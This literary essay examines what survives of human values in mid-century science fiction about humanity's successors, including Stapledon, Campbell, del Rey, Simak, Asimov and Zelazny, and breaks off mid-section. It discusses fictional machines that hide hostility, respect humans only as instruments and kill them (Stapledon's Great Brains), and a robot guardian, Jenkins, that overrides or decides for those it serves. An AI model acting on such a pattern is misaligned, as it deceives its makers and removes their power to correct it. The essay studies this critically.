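# What Survives of Human Values in Mid-Century Fiction about Humanity's Successors

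## What it means for human values to outlast humanity

In science fiction about humanity's successors, machines, redesigned species, joined minds or bodiless intelligences hold the place or power that humans hold now. The theme is older than the science fiction magazines. The SF Encyclopedia's *Posthuman* records that H. G. Wells described an evolved man with a bulging brain and a partly withered body in 1893, though the entry reserves the word "posthuman" for successors produced by technology rather than natural evolution. Many writers returned to the theme between the 1940s and the 1970s, and each had to decide, sometimes without noticing, what would become of the things people had cared about, such as one another, the truth, their dogs and fair treatment.

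A successor, or heir, is any being or system that takes over humanity's place or power after humans die out, leave, merge or lose control. It need not be descended from humans or deserve its position.

### Species, records and motives

Stories about humanity's successors tend to confuse three things that can survive separately: the human species, as living people with descendants; human achievements, as cities, theorems, songs and records; and human concerns, as motives that somebody still acts on.

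A family firm shows how a founder's values, descendants and records can survive independently of one another. Suppose a woman opens a bakery because she wants the families on her street to eat decent bread at a price they can pay. Sixty years later her grandchildren own it. Her name is still over the door and her recipe book is in the safe, but the firm now sells frozen dough to hotels because they pay better, and nobody there has thought about the street in decades. Her family and records have survived, but the concern that started the business has not. Now suppose she had left the shop to an unrelated apprentice who lost the recipe book in a fire and changed the name, but went on feeding the street. Her concern would then have survived without her family or her records.

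The apprentice is a case of value continuity, in which the successor still cares about at least some of what the predecessor cared about, for its own sake. The grandchildren are a case of value loss. They have all the founder's power and more, but what she cared about no longer guides anything. The same definitions apply when humanity is in the founder's place.

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something a person wants only as a means to something else. A woman who swims in a cold lake because she loves it values swimming terminally. Her neighbour swims because his doctor told him to, and would stop if a tablet did the same job. The two look alike to someone watching from the bank. In the same way, a successor that treats people well because it needs them to run the power station will, for as long as it needs them, look very like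 one that is fond of them.

Value continuity comes in degrees, and the term is neutral. People have valued revenge and rank as well as food, so a successor that kept up our feuds would continue some human values. Whether we should want our values to continue is a separate question, and at least one of the writers below doubted that we should.

Five questions bring out how the stories differ.

1. What does the successor carry over? It may be a single ideal, a body of knowledge or a whole way of life.
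2. What is the carrier? A carrier is whatever transmits values to the successor in a story: teaching, commands, records, merged minds or shared descent. A library can transmit what people knew without making any reader care about it.
3. What drops out on the way?
4. Who in the story judges the result? An heir's own good opinion of itself is weak evidence, since an heir that had lost a value might not miss it.
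5. Could anyone still correct a mistake?

### Stapledon's species and minds

The largest model that mid-century writers inherited was *Last and First Men* (1930), by the British novelist Olaf Stapledon. It tells the story of eighteen human species, of which ours is the first, through a narrator who belongs to the last. The book has hardly any characters, and De Abaitua's *The Man Who Saw Humanity From Two Billion Years Away* describes its plot as a causal chain of civilisations rising and falling.

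The fourth species is the nearest thing in the book to a machine successor. The Third Men, who bred animals and plants as a sacred art, quarrelled over how to improve themselves. One party held that intelligence set man apart and wanted to breed strictly for brain. The governing caste answered that man was an animal whose whole nature had to develop together. The brain party went ahead, and after some thousands of years produced a living brain that filled a concrete turret forty feet across, with an electric pump for a heart. This first Great Brain had curiosity and a delight in making things, but no other normal instinct. He felt no tenderness, and no gratitude to the servants who gave their lives to him. He despised his people's love of animals but learned to hide his hostility, and he assured them that his experiments on animals helped to improve all types. They helped him readily. He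 is an unusually clear case of an heir that respects human values only as instruments.

The respect ended when it was no longer useful. The Brain grew ten thousand more of his kind from his own cells. When their research eventually stalled, they ordered the slaughter of every useless animal to free resources for a bigger effort. The Third Men rebelled. They had good reason to think they could win, since they only needed someone to cut the cables that powered the pumps, but the Brains' personal attendants could not bring themselves to do it. Meanwhile, the Brains bred a race of soldiers whose wills they could control at a distance. Within months the Brains had killed all the other Third Men except a few specimens kept in cages.

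Over thousands of years of experiments on the captives, the Brains unexpectedly learned that these people valued one another, love, art, and the activities of their own bodies with the same clear-sighted conviction that the Brains had about knowledge. The Brains concluded that their gravest defect was a limited "insight into values" rather than a failure of intellect, and they traced it to their lack of a body. They could not repair themselves, so they designed the Fifth Men, who had complete human bodies and lived for three thousand years or more. The Brains deliberately made that life finite so that the new species would not mistake itself for life's final expression.

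This loss of values was reversible partly because the Brains still had captives to study, whereas they had kept no specimens of the animals they wiped out. They restored love and art because they cared most about knowledge and had decided that full knowledge required more broadly based minds than theirs. If the one value they kept had not depended on the others, they would have had no reason to bring the others back. Stapledon has the Brains discover that they need broader minds, but he does not argue that minds like theirs would discover it.

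The book ends with a different carrier for human values. The Last Men, on Neptune, learn that a disease spreading among the stars will destroy the sun within about thirty thousand years. They set out to scatter artificial seeds through the galaxy, hoping that these will grow into simple organisms with an evolutionary bias "toward the essentials of human nature". That disposition may survive, but the seeds hold no history, and the Last Men know that the stored experience of all the human species will vanish.

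By the epilogue, twenty thousand years on, radiation has damaged their brains so badly that they can no longer recall why the scattering mattered. They continue it as a religious duty, which the narrator can defend rationally only as loyalty to a purpose they formed when they were wiser. Canavan (2016), in *A Dread Mystery, Compelling Adoration*, treats this as devastating to the consolations of the final pages. But the survivors have also vowed to comfort everyone in distress and seem to mean it, so perhaps they still care about suffering even though the scattering has become a routine.

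The Last Men can also, on rare occasions, join their minds telepathically and wake as a single racial mind. A group mind is many minds joined so that the whole thinks or decides as one, whether or not individuals survive inside it. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's earliest citation for *group mind* is from this same novel, in a passage about Martians who live as clouds. Stapledon's people return from the racial mind as individuals, with a new peace. They hope that a cosmic mind will one day gather up every spirit that ever lived, but they cannot find out whether it will. By 1946 Arthur C. Clarke had written a magazine story in which a character has written a book to prove that all intelligent races would eventually give up individual consciousness. This idea leads to the Overmind of his *Childhood's End*.

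In *Star Maker*, Stapledon (1937) took so wide a view that humanity almost disappeared from it. The narrator leaves an English hillside one night and travels among the stars and their many peoples. All eighteen species of the earlier book share one paragraph, and, as Canavan points out, Stapledon rules out any of the aliens having grown from the scattered seed. In the preface he asks for the will to regard human ideals "with as little human prejudice as possible". He adds that such detachment should lead people to prize those ideals in a new way, not reject them.

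Stapledon is the writer who doubts continuity. In the preface to his 1930 book, he wrote that many of our most cherished ideals would seem puerile to more developed minds. In a text on world citizenship that Canavan found in the Liverpool archive, he said that he was loyal to man only because man was the best thing he knew: "If Martians arrive, and prove better than Man, I put them first." This is generous, but it leaves open who decides what "better" means. A human judge would use human values. Martian judges could make the same mistake as the Great Brains, who for thousands of years took their own blindness for a sign of their superiority.

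### Campbell's curious machine

The other, much smaller model is *Twilight* (Campbell, 1934), which John W. Campbell, now better known as an editor, published under the name Don A. Stuart. In the story, a hitch-hiker tells a Nevada driver that he comes from the year 3059 and has just visited a time seven million years later. He found cities there that had been empty for three hundred thousand years. The taxis still ran and a restaurant still served him a meal, because the builders had made machines that repaired one another and had not instructed them to stop.

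The few people left were kindly and long-lived, with enormous heads. When the traveller asked, one of them did mathematics in his head that the traveller would have needed a machine for. Left to themselves, they did almost nothing with their minds, because they had very nearly lost their curiosity. In a city of a hundred thousand, one child was born in a month. No other species could take over, because the people's ancestors had exterminated first diseases and insects, then the man-eating animals, then nearly everything else, and even the dogs had died out.

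*Twilight* clearly separates the three kinds of survival. The achievements are in perfect order and the species barely survives, but one motive, curiosity, is gone. Before he leaves, the traveller finds five thinking machines that somebody switched off ages ago, links them together and orders them to build a machine that has what man has lost, "a curious machine". He goes home without learning whether they succeed.

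The ending is less comforting when the five questions are applied to it. The traveller tries to pass on a single trait, curiosity, by giving an order. The order leaves out the last people's kindness, though he noticed it at once. He alone decides what to pass on. He loves science and thinks curiosity is the one thing that made man great, and he does not record asking the people of that age what they would have wanted from an heir. If he made a mistake, he is no longer there to correct it, and the people who remain do not know how to start a thinking machine, let alone redirect one. Four years earlier Stapledon had described an heir with curiosity, constructiveness and little else, and it kept its makers in cages. Campbell's traveller values curiosity at least partly because he believes that science raised mankind, but a machine that was only curious would have no reason to raise anybody.

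### What fiction can and cannot show

These two stories, even taken together, are not evidence that curious machines are dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who later argued that human value is fragile, gave the standard warning against treating fiction as evidence. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people who would never call *The Terminator* a prophecy still reason from it as if it were a historical case from a planet much like ours.

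One of his reasons is that storytellers choose what makes a good story. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without another civilisation replacing it. Fiction about humanity's successors includes a successor by definition, so we cannot use it to judge how likely humanity is to have one.

Another reason is that a story contains no probabilities. An author may be deeply unsure what the future holds but must still choose definite events for the plot. Yudkowsky also thinks that most of the work in answering a hard question goes into finding the possibilities that deserve attention, and that a vivid story skips this work. He measures the work in bits of evidence, each of which halves the field of possibilities. Someone who begins by asking whether machines will put us in capsules, as in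 *The Matrix*, has jumped to a 100-bit proposition without the 98 bits of evidence needed to single it out. The remaining two bits are easier to find. Worst of all, in his view, borrowed fictions stop people from using their own imaginations.

Stapledon would have accepted much of this. He disclaimed prophecy, called his book "an essay in myth creation", and wrote that an author can only pick one thread from a tangle of equally valid possibilities.

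Stories have more modest uses. A coherent story in which human knowledge survives but nobody cares about anything it was for is enough to refute the assumption that human values are safe as long as human knowledge is. The story can be unlikely as long as it is conceivable. Stories also record what their authors took for granted, often where the plot needed something to be true and the author simply supplied it, as with the Great Brains' late insight.

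Hardly any of these writers used a phrase like "value continuity". That is a later reader's question, and applying it to their stories can mislead. They were more likely to ask what was human, or what made man great, and their answers came from a particular tradition. Connolly (2017), in *Bio/Techno/Homo*, a study of the idea of the human in British and American science fiction up to the 1970s, argues that the genre was reluctant to move beyond a narrow humanism built on scientific rationalism, belief in progress and an instrumental view of nature. A story of the period that says the human spirit has survived may therefore mean only the part of it that the author valued most. Campbell's traveller, for example, gave a scientist's answer when asked what mankind most needed to keep.

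## Ideals kept by robot custodians: del Rey's "Though Dreamers Die" and Simak's City

Lester del Rey's "Though Dreamers Die" appeared in February 1944 in *Astounding Science-Fiction*, which Campbell by then edited. Ten years after Campbell's traveller ordered a curious machine, del Rey's story gave a similar decision to a man with much less time and much better machines. A few months later the same magazine began printing the stories that Clifford Simak, a Minneapolis journalist, would collect as *City*. Both writers invented custodians, characters who keep some human ideal going when the humans themselves are dead or gone. In del Rey's story a man chooses the ideal and robots carry out his choice, while in Simak's stories a robot does most of the choosing.

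### Jorgen's last order

In "Though Dreamers Die", Jorgen wakes from suspended animation on a starship that has flown for ninety years at close to the speed of light. A plague had killed everyone on Earth and reached the settlers on Mars, so a shipload of people fled towards the stars, asleep, while robots flew the ship. James Wallace Harris, who retells the plot at Classics of Science Fiction, notes that the robots invented artificial gravity and a way of controlling inertia during the voyage, so they can do original research while their masters sleep. The plague came aboard too, and Jorgen is the only human survivor, with five robots named One to Five.

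Harris describes Jorgen as immune to the disease, which seems to be a mistake. SF Magazines' *Astounding Science-Fiction v32n06, February 1944*, a review of the whole issue, says he shows its early signs, and a passage reprinted there from the magazine calls him "one slowly dying man". His illness matters to the story's argument because it prevents him from living among the robots for decades and gradually persuading them. He has to settle everything at once, and he will never find out whether he got it right.

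The ship reaches a world rather better than Earth, with familiar-looking plants and no intelligent life. It lands near a natural harbour, and Five describes the city that people could have built there. Until then Jorgen has been grieving as the last of his kind. Listening to Five, he decides that the robots are humanity's equals and heirs, and that they can carry on what people dreamed of.

In del Rey's "Though Dreamers Die", Jorgen tells the robots to build a civilisation of their own. A robot named Five answers that robots could never be happy without people. So Jorgen orders them to lie down and erase everything they know about human beings. He then leaves in the ship, and a picture of the solar system stays behind.

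Presumably, he sees from Five's description that the robots already have the aspiration, and from the inventions that they have the ability. Their attachment to people holds them back, and soon there will be no people. Robots that remember their masters may spend their lives missing them or keeping the place ready for their return. Erasing the memory would leave them with nobody to wait for, so they could begin.

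Del Rey had written about this difficulty before in his first story, "The Faithful" (1938), about intelligent talking dogs that humans bred and then left behind. According to SFcrowsnest's *Early Del Rey by Lester Del Rey (book review)*, the dogs suffer from a lack of hands and a lingering dependence on the vanished human race. Jorgen's robots have hands, and he intends to end their dependence on humans.

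But the cure is an order, and it works because the robots are still servants when Jorgen gives it. Five has told him what robots want. Jorgen overrules him, for the robots' own good as he sees it, and leaves them unable to complain afterwards. This is defensible if engineers gave the robots their attachment to people to make them useful, because removing it would then be more like freeing a prisoner than injuring a friend. But Five's remark could just as well express love, as it would if a widow said she would never be happy without her husband. If Five was fond of people, Jorgen removed one of the robots' most human traits in order to make them his heirs.

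It is also unclear whether Five would keep the same aspiration. He pictured a city for people, and the speech that convinced Jorgen is consistent with two reasons for wanting one. Five may have thought a fine harbour with a thriving city beside it was good whoever lived there. If so, he can wake with no idea of people, look at the same water and want the same thing for robots, and Jorgen's plan works. Or he may have wanted the city because people would have been happy in it. In that case the plan fails, because erasing Five's knowledge of people also erases his reason for wanting the city. He would be left with an ability to design houses that no robot needs.

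### An ideal without a known source

If the plan works, the robots will wake up wanting to build and explore without knowing where the wish came from. They need not have lost anything essential, since people are mostly in the same position. Hardly anyone remembers who first taught them to take turns, but they still do it. Rejecting an ideal because of its origin is a familiar mistake in reasoning, and it would be just as odd to say that nobody can hold an ideal without knowing its history.

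Some ideals, such as loyalty or gratitude to humanity, are about their source, so a robot that has never heard of humanity cannot hold them. Under Jorgen's order, the robots can therefore keep general ideals, such as the wish to explore, but not any concern for human beings in particular.

Forgetting the source of an ideal also makes it harder to apply to new cases. Suppose the robots spread to a second planet and find small, slow animals living where the next city should go. A robot that knew why people built cities could ask whether this one would serve the same purpose. If it had only the wish to build, it would have to work out a purpose for itself. It might do that well, even better than we would. But once Stapledon's Last Men had forgotten why they were scattering their seeds, they could only carry on or stop, and could not improve the plan.

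In Robert Moore Williams's earlier story "Robots Return", which SFcrowsnest dates to the September 1938 *Astounding*, robots come to an Earth without people and discover who made their kind. Del Rey admired the story and imagined what might have come before it, according to Eamonn Murphy's review of the 1975 collection in which del Rey included notes on his early career.

Williams had already written about robots who did not know their makers, so del Rey had to get the robots in his story into that condition by the end. The lost memory was settled before he started writing, and Jorgen's argument that robots must forget us to be free was his way of explaining it. An argument built backwards from its conclusion can still be sound, but because del Rey needed this one for his plot, the story is poor evidence that he believed heirs in general are better off ignorant.

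Jorgen also leaves the robots a way to learn the truth. In Harris's account, he decides to leave a drawing of the solar system, hoping they will one day find humanity's first home. In the account at SF Magazines, he notices just before leaving that Five has kept a picture of the planets. Both can be true if Five kept the picture and Jorgen let it stay. The second version is more interesting because Five would have kept part of what his master was taking from him.

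With the picture in place, the order looks more like a sealed adoption file than permanent erasure. The robots will learn about their makers only after they have built too much of their own to go back to being servants. This is a better plan than keeping them ignorant forever, but it leaves them only a location. They can find the ruins of the people who made them, but the ruins will not show them what Jorgen hoped they would become, or that a robot once said he could not be happy without humans.

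### What Simak's Dogs inherit

Simak said years later, in a remark reprinted in Black Gate's *A World Gone to the Dogs*, that he had written the *City* series "in a revulsion against mass killing" and to protest against war. His heirs to humanity have to keep an ideal that people professed but kept breaking, whereas del Rey's have to keep a dream going after the dreamers died of an illness.

The eight original City stories appeared between 1944 and 1951, and the ninth, "Epilog", in 1973. They follow the Webster family and their robot Jenkins over many thousands of years. When Simak collected the first eight in a book in 1952, he added notes by a learned Dog, for whom the stories are ancient legends and Man may be only a myth. The Dogs of the later stories call all humans "websters". They are roughly what Jorgen wanted his robots to become, heirs who live by an ideal but know only vaguely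 who gave it to them.

Nobody originally planned for the Dogs to become humanity's heirs. Bruce Webster gave dogs the power of speech partly out of guilt that his grandfather Jerome had failed to save Juwain, a great Martian philosopher. Simak Bibliography's *Census* adds that Bruce hoped two intelligent but dissimilar races, working together, might improve the human condition. The Dogs began as partners in a human project and became heirs because the humans left it.

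Most of humanity leaves for Jupiter. Nearly two thousand years later, Jon Webster goes back to the family house and finds the Dogs working on a brotherhood of animals. He sees a civilisation heading "in a direction that man passed by without a second glance", a phrase quoted in Black Gate's *Stories the Dogs Tell*. The last five thousand people on Earth live in Geneva and have nothing to do but pursue hobbies, and Webster concludes that mankind has wasted its time. He returns to Geneva and seals off the entire city so that the Dogs can have their chance, which makes a human the first character in *City* to protect the heirs by shutting humans away. He then puts himself into suspended animation.

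Jenkins stays outside with the Dogs. He had misjudged a human's wishes much earlier, in "Huddling Place" (1944). Jerome Webster, a surgeon who can hardly bear to leave his house, finally decides to fly to Mars and operate on Juwain. He then learns that Jenkins has sent the ship away because he was sure his master could not possibly want to go. Jenkins relied on a lifetime's knowledge of Jerome and was wrong on the one occasion when it mattered. This mistake is a reason for caution about his later verdict on the whole human race.

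By the time of "Aesop" (1947), another five thousand years on, most animals can talk and killing is forbidden. John Ower (1979) gives the closest study of how this peace works in *"Aesop" and the Ambiguity of Clifford Simak's City*. He points out that the Dogs have set up feeding stations so that no wolf needs to hunt, but wolves still kill in secret. The Dogs keep order with wardens and spies. Jenkins, who can read minds by now, finds blood hunger in a weasel's mind, along with a fear of the Dogs that keeps it from killing.

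The Dogs value not killing for its own sake, while the weasel treats it as a way to stay out of trouble. Ower calls the enforcement the methods of the police state. That is a little harsh on the Dogs, since every human society that forbids murder also employs police. But he is right that seven thousand years of Jenkins's care have produced one species that holds the ideal and many that merely comply. Jenkins has also begun to worry about overpopulation, since neither killing nor disease keeps the animals' numbers down.

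### The robin and the cobbly

A few people were outside Geneva when Webster sealed it, and their descendants live among the animals. In "Aesop" one of these descendants, a boy named Peter, reinvents the bow and kills a robin with it, apparently by accident. Lupus the wolf eats the robin to get rid of the evidence and offers to kill a squirrel who might tell. He later advises Peter to run away, but Peter refuses because he intends to confess and accept the consequences.

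Meanwhile a cobbly, a cunning predator from another dimension, has entered the Dogs' world and started killing, and the Dogs cannot stop it. Peter faces it and wins, and Jenkins admires his courage. Jenkins then takes Peter and all the other humans at large to another dimension so that the Dogs' brotherhood can continue.

Jenkins has a serious case, because a wolf that kills in secret will never be more than a wolf, but a boy who has made a bow has begun a development whose outcome Jenkins remembers. Ower identifies the danger as killer instinct joined to mechanical inventiveness, and adds that humans with such a weapon, allied with the resentful carnivores, could destroy the whole peace. On this view, the robin's death matters much less than the fact that a human child, after thousands of years without weapons, thought of one unaided.

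The exile punishes the wrong people. Lupus is allowed to stay although he has killed on purpose, destroyed evidence and proposed a second killing to cover up the first, while many of the people sent away have harmed nobody. In the hours before his exile, Peter shows honesty and courage, which are human ideals as much as gentleness is. Jenkins notices the courage but still sends him away.

Critics disagree about what Simak thought of this. Thomas Clareson read *City* as a beast fable in which Simak judges mankind by contrasting violent men with gentle Dogs. Ower finds the story more ambivalent. In Ower's reading, Peter's bravery seems to draw on the same anger that makes him dangerous, so the Dogs cannot breed out their own wolfish aggression without also losing their ability to defend themselves, and perhaps some of the energy behind human achievement. Ower's reading fits the plot better,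 since a simple fable in praise of the Dogs would hardly need a human boy to rescue them.

Ower also reads the cobbly as a symbol of Peter's own lust to kill, and he thinks this reading justifies the exile Jenkins imposes. This argument is less persuasive because, as Ower himself says, every carnivore on Earth shares that lust, so it cannot explain why only the humans have to leave.

Jenkins's actions in City pose a problem for anyone who hopes to entrust human values to a loyal guardian. He has served the Websters loyally for thousands of years and wants nothing for himself. But human values can conflict, and a guardian who tries to preserve some of them may find that the main threat comes from people acting on the others. Jenkins chooses to preserve the refusal to kill, and he protects it from humans, the only creatures on Earth who might have disputed his choice.

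In fairness to Jenkins, any custodian has to choose which values to pass on, as parents and teachers do. Nobody could teach mercy and vengeance with equal enthusiasm. But children can usually find out later what their parents left out, by reading or talking to the neighbours, and change their minds, whereas the Dogs have no neighbours left to ask.

### The simple way

The eighth story, "The Simple Way", shows a drawback of the selection. Ants are taking over the Earth. Long before, a human mutant named Joe gave them their start by sheltering an anthill from the winter, so that they would not have to begin again each spring. He kicked the hill over once they were making little carts. The ants are now building a vast structure that keeps spreading, and nobody can discover what it is for.

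The ants are also heirs, in a sense. A human gave them their opportunity, as a human gave the Dogs theirs, but no robot like Jenkins taught them. They may have excellent reasons for their building, but the Dogs cannot learn what those reasons are. The Dogs therefore cannot bargain with the ants or tell whether the building that is displacing them has value to anyone.

Jenkins goes to Geneva and wakes Jon Webster to ask what people used to do about ants. Webster tells him they used poison, but Jenkins does not pass this on. TTRPBC's *City Question 7*, a discussion among readers, opens with the fair question of whether it made sense for this robot to decide the fate of every creature on the planet.

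Jenkins's best argument is that giving the Dogs the recipe would also teach them that they may kill when the stakes are high enough. This would replace their ideal, which has no exceptions, with one that their descendants would argue over, disputing how high the stakes must be. He has seen where that led before. An heir that has never killed may be safe in a way that an heir that kills only for good reasons is not.

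Philosophers sometimes distinguish between honouring a value and promoting it. A person honours peace by never breaking it and promotes it by bringing about as much of it as possible. Jenkins chooses to honour the Dogs' ideal, and he does so perfectly by withholding the poison. Someone who wanted to promote it would have to consider the animals who lose their homes as the ants' building spreads, and the end of an arrangement under which wolves and squirrels had more or less stopped eating one another. They might still refuse to poison the ants, because ants are animals too, but the decision would be hard, and the Dogs should have had a part in it.

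The Dogs' ideal is only partly to blame for the loss. Ower observes that they lack chemistry, so they could not have made the poison unaided even if they had been willing. Jenkins could have helped them, since he had just been talking to a man who knew the remedy, but he did not ask whether they wanted it. Jenkins decided for the Dogs to give up the Earth rather than kill. Readers may admire them for that decision, but we do not know whether they would have made it themselves.

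Kirkus Reviews (1952) took the ending to mean that the ants would annihilate the Dogs. The notes in the book suggest a milder outcome, since the Dogs who write them live on some other world. The Dogs, then, lost the Earth because they held to the ideal they had inherited. In "Epilog", Jenkins has stayed behind on Earth, and the ants there have died out.

### The people who went to Jupiter

Jenkins judges humanity by the few who stayed behind. "Desertion" (1944) explains how the others left. Researchers on Jupiter have a machine that converts a man into a loper, a native animal that can live unprotected in conditions that would kill a human at once. The volunteers go out into the storm and do not come back. Kent Fowler, who has been sending them, finally goes himself and takes his old dog Towser. Outside, the two find that they can talk to each other, that the deadly planet is beautiful, and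 that their minds work better than before. They understand why nobody returned, and neither can face going back.

Jenkins passes one ideal on to another species, whereas the lopers are the same people in different bodies. They keep their memories and, if Fowler and Towser are typical, their affections, but they give up human hands and faces and every pleasure that belongs to a human body. Stapledon's Great Brains lost their feeling for love and art along with their bodies, whereas Simak suggests that a better body might give people more to love.

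The lopers say that their new life is better, but they are heirs judging themselves, so Fowler's conduct is better evidence than his opinion. In the next story, "Paradise" (1946), he does go back and becomes a man again to tell everyone else what they are missing. He would have had no reason to do this if he had stopped caring about people.

Tyler Webster, who holds high office on Earth, sees that Fowler's news will empty the planet. He could stop it by killing Fowler before he talks, but he cannot bring himself to do it because people have by then given up killing one another. According to EBSCO's summary of the novel, most of humankind goes to Jupiter once the news is out.

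Thousands of years before Jenkins keeps quiet about the poison, a man lets people abandon the Earth rather than violate the same principle by killing. This counts against Jenkins's belief that human beings cannot be cured, since they had stopped killing, at least for a time, without a robot to keep the means from them. The later stories stay on Earth with the Dogs, so readers never learn whether the people on Jupiter killed again.

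## Memories without people: Asimov's "The Last Question" and Zelazny's "For a Breath I Tarry"

Jenkins misjudged at least one Webster badly, but he never stopped being fond of the family. A machine could know far more about people than he did without being fond of any of them. Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956) ends with a computer that has absorbed everything people ever learned, along with their minds, and Asimov presents this as a triumph. In Roger Zelazny's "For a Breath I Tarry" (1966), a machine reads every surviving human book and is still unmoved by a sunset.

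### A question that outlives the people who asked it

"The Last Question" opens in 2061, when two technicians, Adell and Lupov, bet five dollars over drinks on whether the universe must eventually run down. They ask Multivac, a computer with miles of flashing panels, and it answers that it has insufficient data. Over the next ten trillion years, people put the question to a series of ever better computers and get the same reply.

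People understand less about these machines in each episode. Adell and Lupov have a vague notion of how Multivac works, and they still feed it data and translate its answers. Jerrodd, who is emigrating with his wife and two daughters, knows hardly anything about the computer that steers their ship and has almost forgotten what the "ac" in its name stands for. About twenty thousand years after Multivac, two officials consult the Galactic AC through a two-inch cube, and one of them wonders whether he will ever see the machine itself. Later still, human minds drift between galaxies while their bodies lie in storage on the planets. By then, computers have long been designing and building their own successors without human help.

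Cooperman, in *Insufficient Data for a Meaningful Answer*, sees the same slide in the characters' names, which become more like the names of machines. She reads the final merger as the deepest stage of dependence. The names are weak evidence, since an official called VJ-23X compares ages with his colleague much as anyone might, but the plot supports her reading. When the merger comes, nobody outside the computer can check what it is or what will happen to the minds that join.

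All human minds first merge into one, which Asimov calls Man. Then, as the last star fades, they fuse one by one with the computer, now called AC, until only AC exists. Matter, energy, space and time have ended. AC works through every possible relationship in its data and learns how to reverse the running-down of the universe, but no human is left to tell. It decides to demonstrate the answer instead, and says, "Let there be light".

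At this point the data, the question, and the will to answer it survive. Asimov does not mention friendship, any particular person, or anything that anybody enjoyed. These omissions prove little, because the story is short and Asimov described his task in a headnote as telling several trillion years of human history. But he also writes that AC existed only for the sake of the last question. If AC had still cared about something else, such as the people it had taken in, it would have had another reason to exist.

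The people who asked the question had many other reasons to exist. Jerrodd asks because his daughters are crying about the stars going out. He gets the usual reply, tells the girls that the computer will take care of everything, and destroys the printed slip. Zee Prime, a wandering mind, asks because he does not want to die, even billions of years from now. Both want the answer as a means to something else. AC keeps looking for it after there is nobody left to comfort or save, so what was an instrumental value for them has become the only terminal value left.

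The question began to change the first time it was asked. Adell had to put it to Multivac in symbols, and Asimov gives two versions of it in words. In one, Adell asks whether mankind will be able to restore the sun to its youth after it has died. In the other, which may be simpler, he asks how to massively decrease the universe's net entropy, a measure of how far things have run down. This second version leaves out mankind and the sun, and it is the one that AC finally answers.

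AC's new universe may have people in it. AC creates it with the words "Let there be light", which in Genesis are followed within days by the creation of Adam. AC first spends a timeless interval considering how best to proceed, but the story ends when the light appears, so we never learn what AC means by "best".

### Who says the merger was a gain?

As the minds fuse with AC, Asimov writes, each body loses its mental identity "in a manner that was somehow not a loss but a gain". It is hard to see who could know this. The fused minds no longer have separate lives to compare with the new one. Man's last mind pauses before joining, but it looks out at the dark and asks about entropy again, not about how the others are. AC, the heir, never confirms the gain, and would be vouching for itself if it did. The claim therefore rests on the narrator, whose "somehow" leaves the gain unexplained.

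On a more generous reading, the fused minds might live on inside AC and keep their loves despite losing their separateness, in which case they learned the answer when AC did. But Asimov says there was now no man to receive the answer, then dismisses the problem with "No matter". He had also shown earlier that this kind of assurance does little to console. When Zee Prime hears that mankind's original star has died, the computer tells him that the people's bodies are safe on a replacement world. He accepts this but still feels an overwhelming sense of loss.

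Asimov probably meant the assurance sincerely. Clarke's *Childhood's End*, in which human children join the Overmind, was already in print. *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon* (2025) describes how the characters in Asimov's late novels accept a galaxy-wide collective consciousness as the natural and desired course of history. He wrote those novels from 1982 onwards, so they are weak evidence of what he thought in 1956, but they make it less likely that he was being ironic about the gain.

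### Frost and the piece of ice

Zelazny's *For a Breath I Tarry* first appeared in the magazine *New Worlds* in March 1966, according to Worlds Without End's page on the story. Humans have died out, leaving two computers with orders to rebuild the Earth. Solcom is in orbit, and its backup, Divcom, is deep underground and was to take over if Solcom was damaged. A stray missile hit Solcom, which then repaired itself. Divcom claims that any damage put it in charge, while Solcom claims that only irreparable damage would have. With no humans left to tell them what the order meant, each has been knocking down what the other builds for ages.

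Frost, a forty-foot cube at the North Pole, runs the northern hemisphere for Solcom. The job takes him a few hours a day. After one of his exploring robots digs up some knives and carved tusks, he takes up Man as a hobby. In a century of searching, he finds several bathtubs, seventeen buttons and half a toilet seat. Then Mordel, a small robot who turns out to work for Divcom, arrives with a book on human physiology.

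Frost believes that with enough data he could become a man. Mordel picks up a piece of ice to show him why he is wrong. Frost can tell its weight, composition and temperature at a glance, which no human could do without instruments, but a human would know that it was cold. Frost replies that he would know this too if he learned the temperature below which people call things cold. Mordel says that this would only be another measurement, because cold is a sensation that depends on having a human body. In people, such sensations led to feelings, which led to other feelings, until their state of mind had little to do with the ice.

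Frost's proposal is better than Mordel allows. With the right threshold, he could sort every object on Earth into cold and not cold just as people did. He would still lack whatever makes a person drop a piece of ice. But Mordel's confidence is odd, because he is also a machine and has never felt cold.

They agree that Divcom will open its library to Frost, and that if Frost ever concludes he cannot become a man, he will serve Divcom for as long as he functions.

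### Books, senses, art and a body

Frost begins by reading. Mordel brings him a hundred or more books a week for a little over a century, more than half a million in all. Mordel then brings recordings of plays, and after those, hairbrushes, a football and a doorknob. Frost thinks this over for several years and decides that he needs to perceive things as people did.

Frost builds himself eyes, ears and organs of smell and taste, and Mordel takes him to see the California redwoods at sunset. Frost reports that the sunset was like a sunrise in reverse. While there, they meet the Ancient Ore-Crusher, a machine that accidentally killed the last man on Earth and has had to carry his bones ever since. The bones give its words the force of a human command, so every machine it meets must stop and hear its confession. It does not recognise Frost as a man, and he tears out his new senses. He tries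 a second set, made partly of organic material, at the Grand Canyon and Niagara Falls, with no more success. He says that his input now matches a human being's but the results do not. Mordel points out that many animals had senses like ours without being human.

Next, Frost tries art. In the gallery of Bright Defile, the last human city, he sees only shapes and pigments. He carves a perfect copy of a statue there, an old woman hiding her face in horror, and feels nothing. Mordel explains that a work is art only the first time it is made, so Frost makes something new, a plain stone cube representing himself. Finally, he paints a lake, varying the colours and scale at random. Mordel is not sure whether the painting is art and takes it away. Divcom evaluates it for nearly a century and decides that it is not art.

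Mordel comes closer than anyone else in the story to talking about values when he explains the failure. He says that human artists picked out features that seemed significant to them because of how people live. Frost can remove a hill from a picture, but no hill in the valley matters to him more than any other, so he has to choose at random.

Frost then gives up on imitation. He finds seventeen people frozen under the icecap, revives some of their cells and grows human bodies with blank brains. He transfers his mind into one of them for five minutes. The man falls off the table, curls up and cries, and when Mordel asks what he wants, he manages to say that he is afraid. Back in his own circuits, Frost complains of light, noise and smells, none of which he could measure. He says that he has failed and that nothing matters, including the Earth and himself.

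### What the machines do with a man

Solcom had tried to forbid the experiment because it interfered with the plan for rebuilding. Frost asked what the plan was for, and Solcom could only say that Man had ordered it. Frost explained that people had wanted somewhere to live, and asked, "What good is a house with no one to live in it?"

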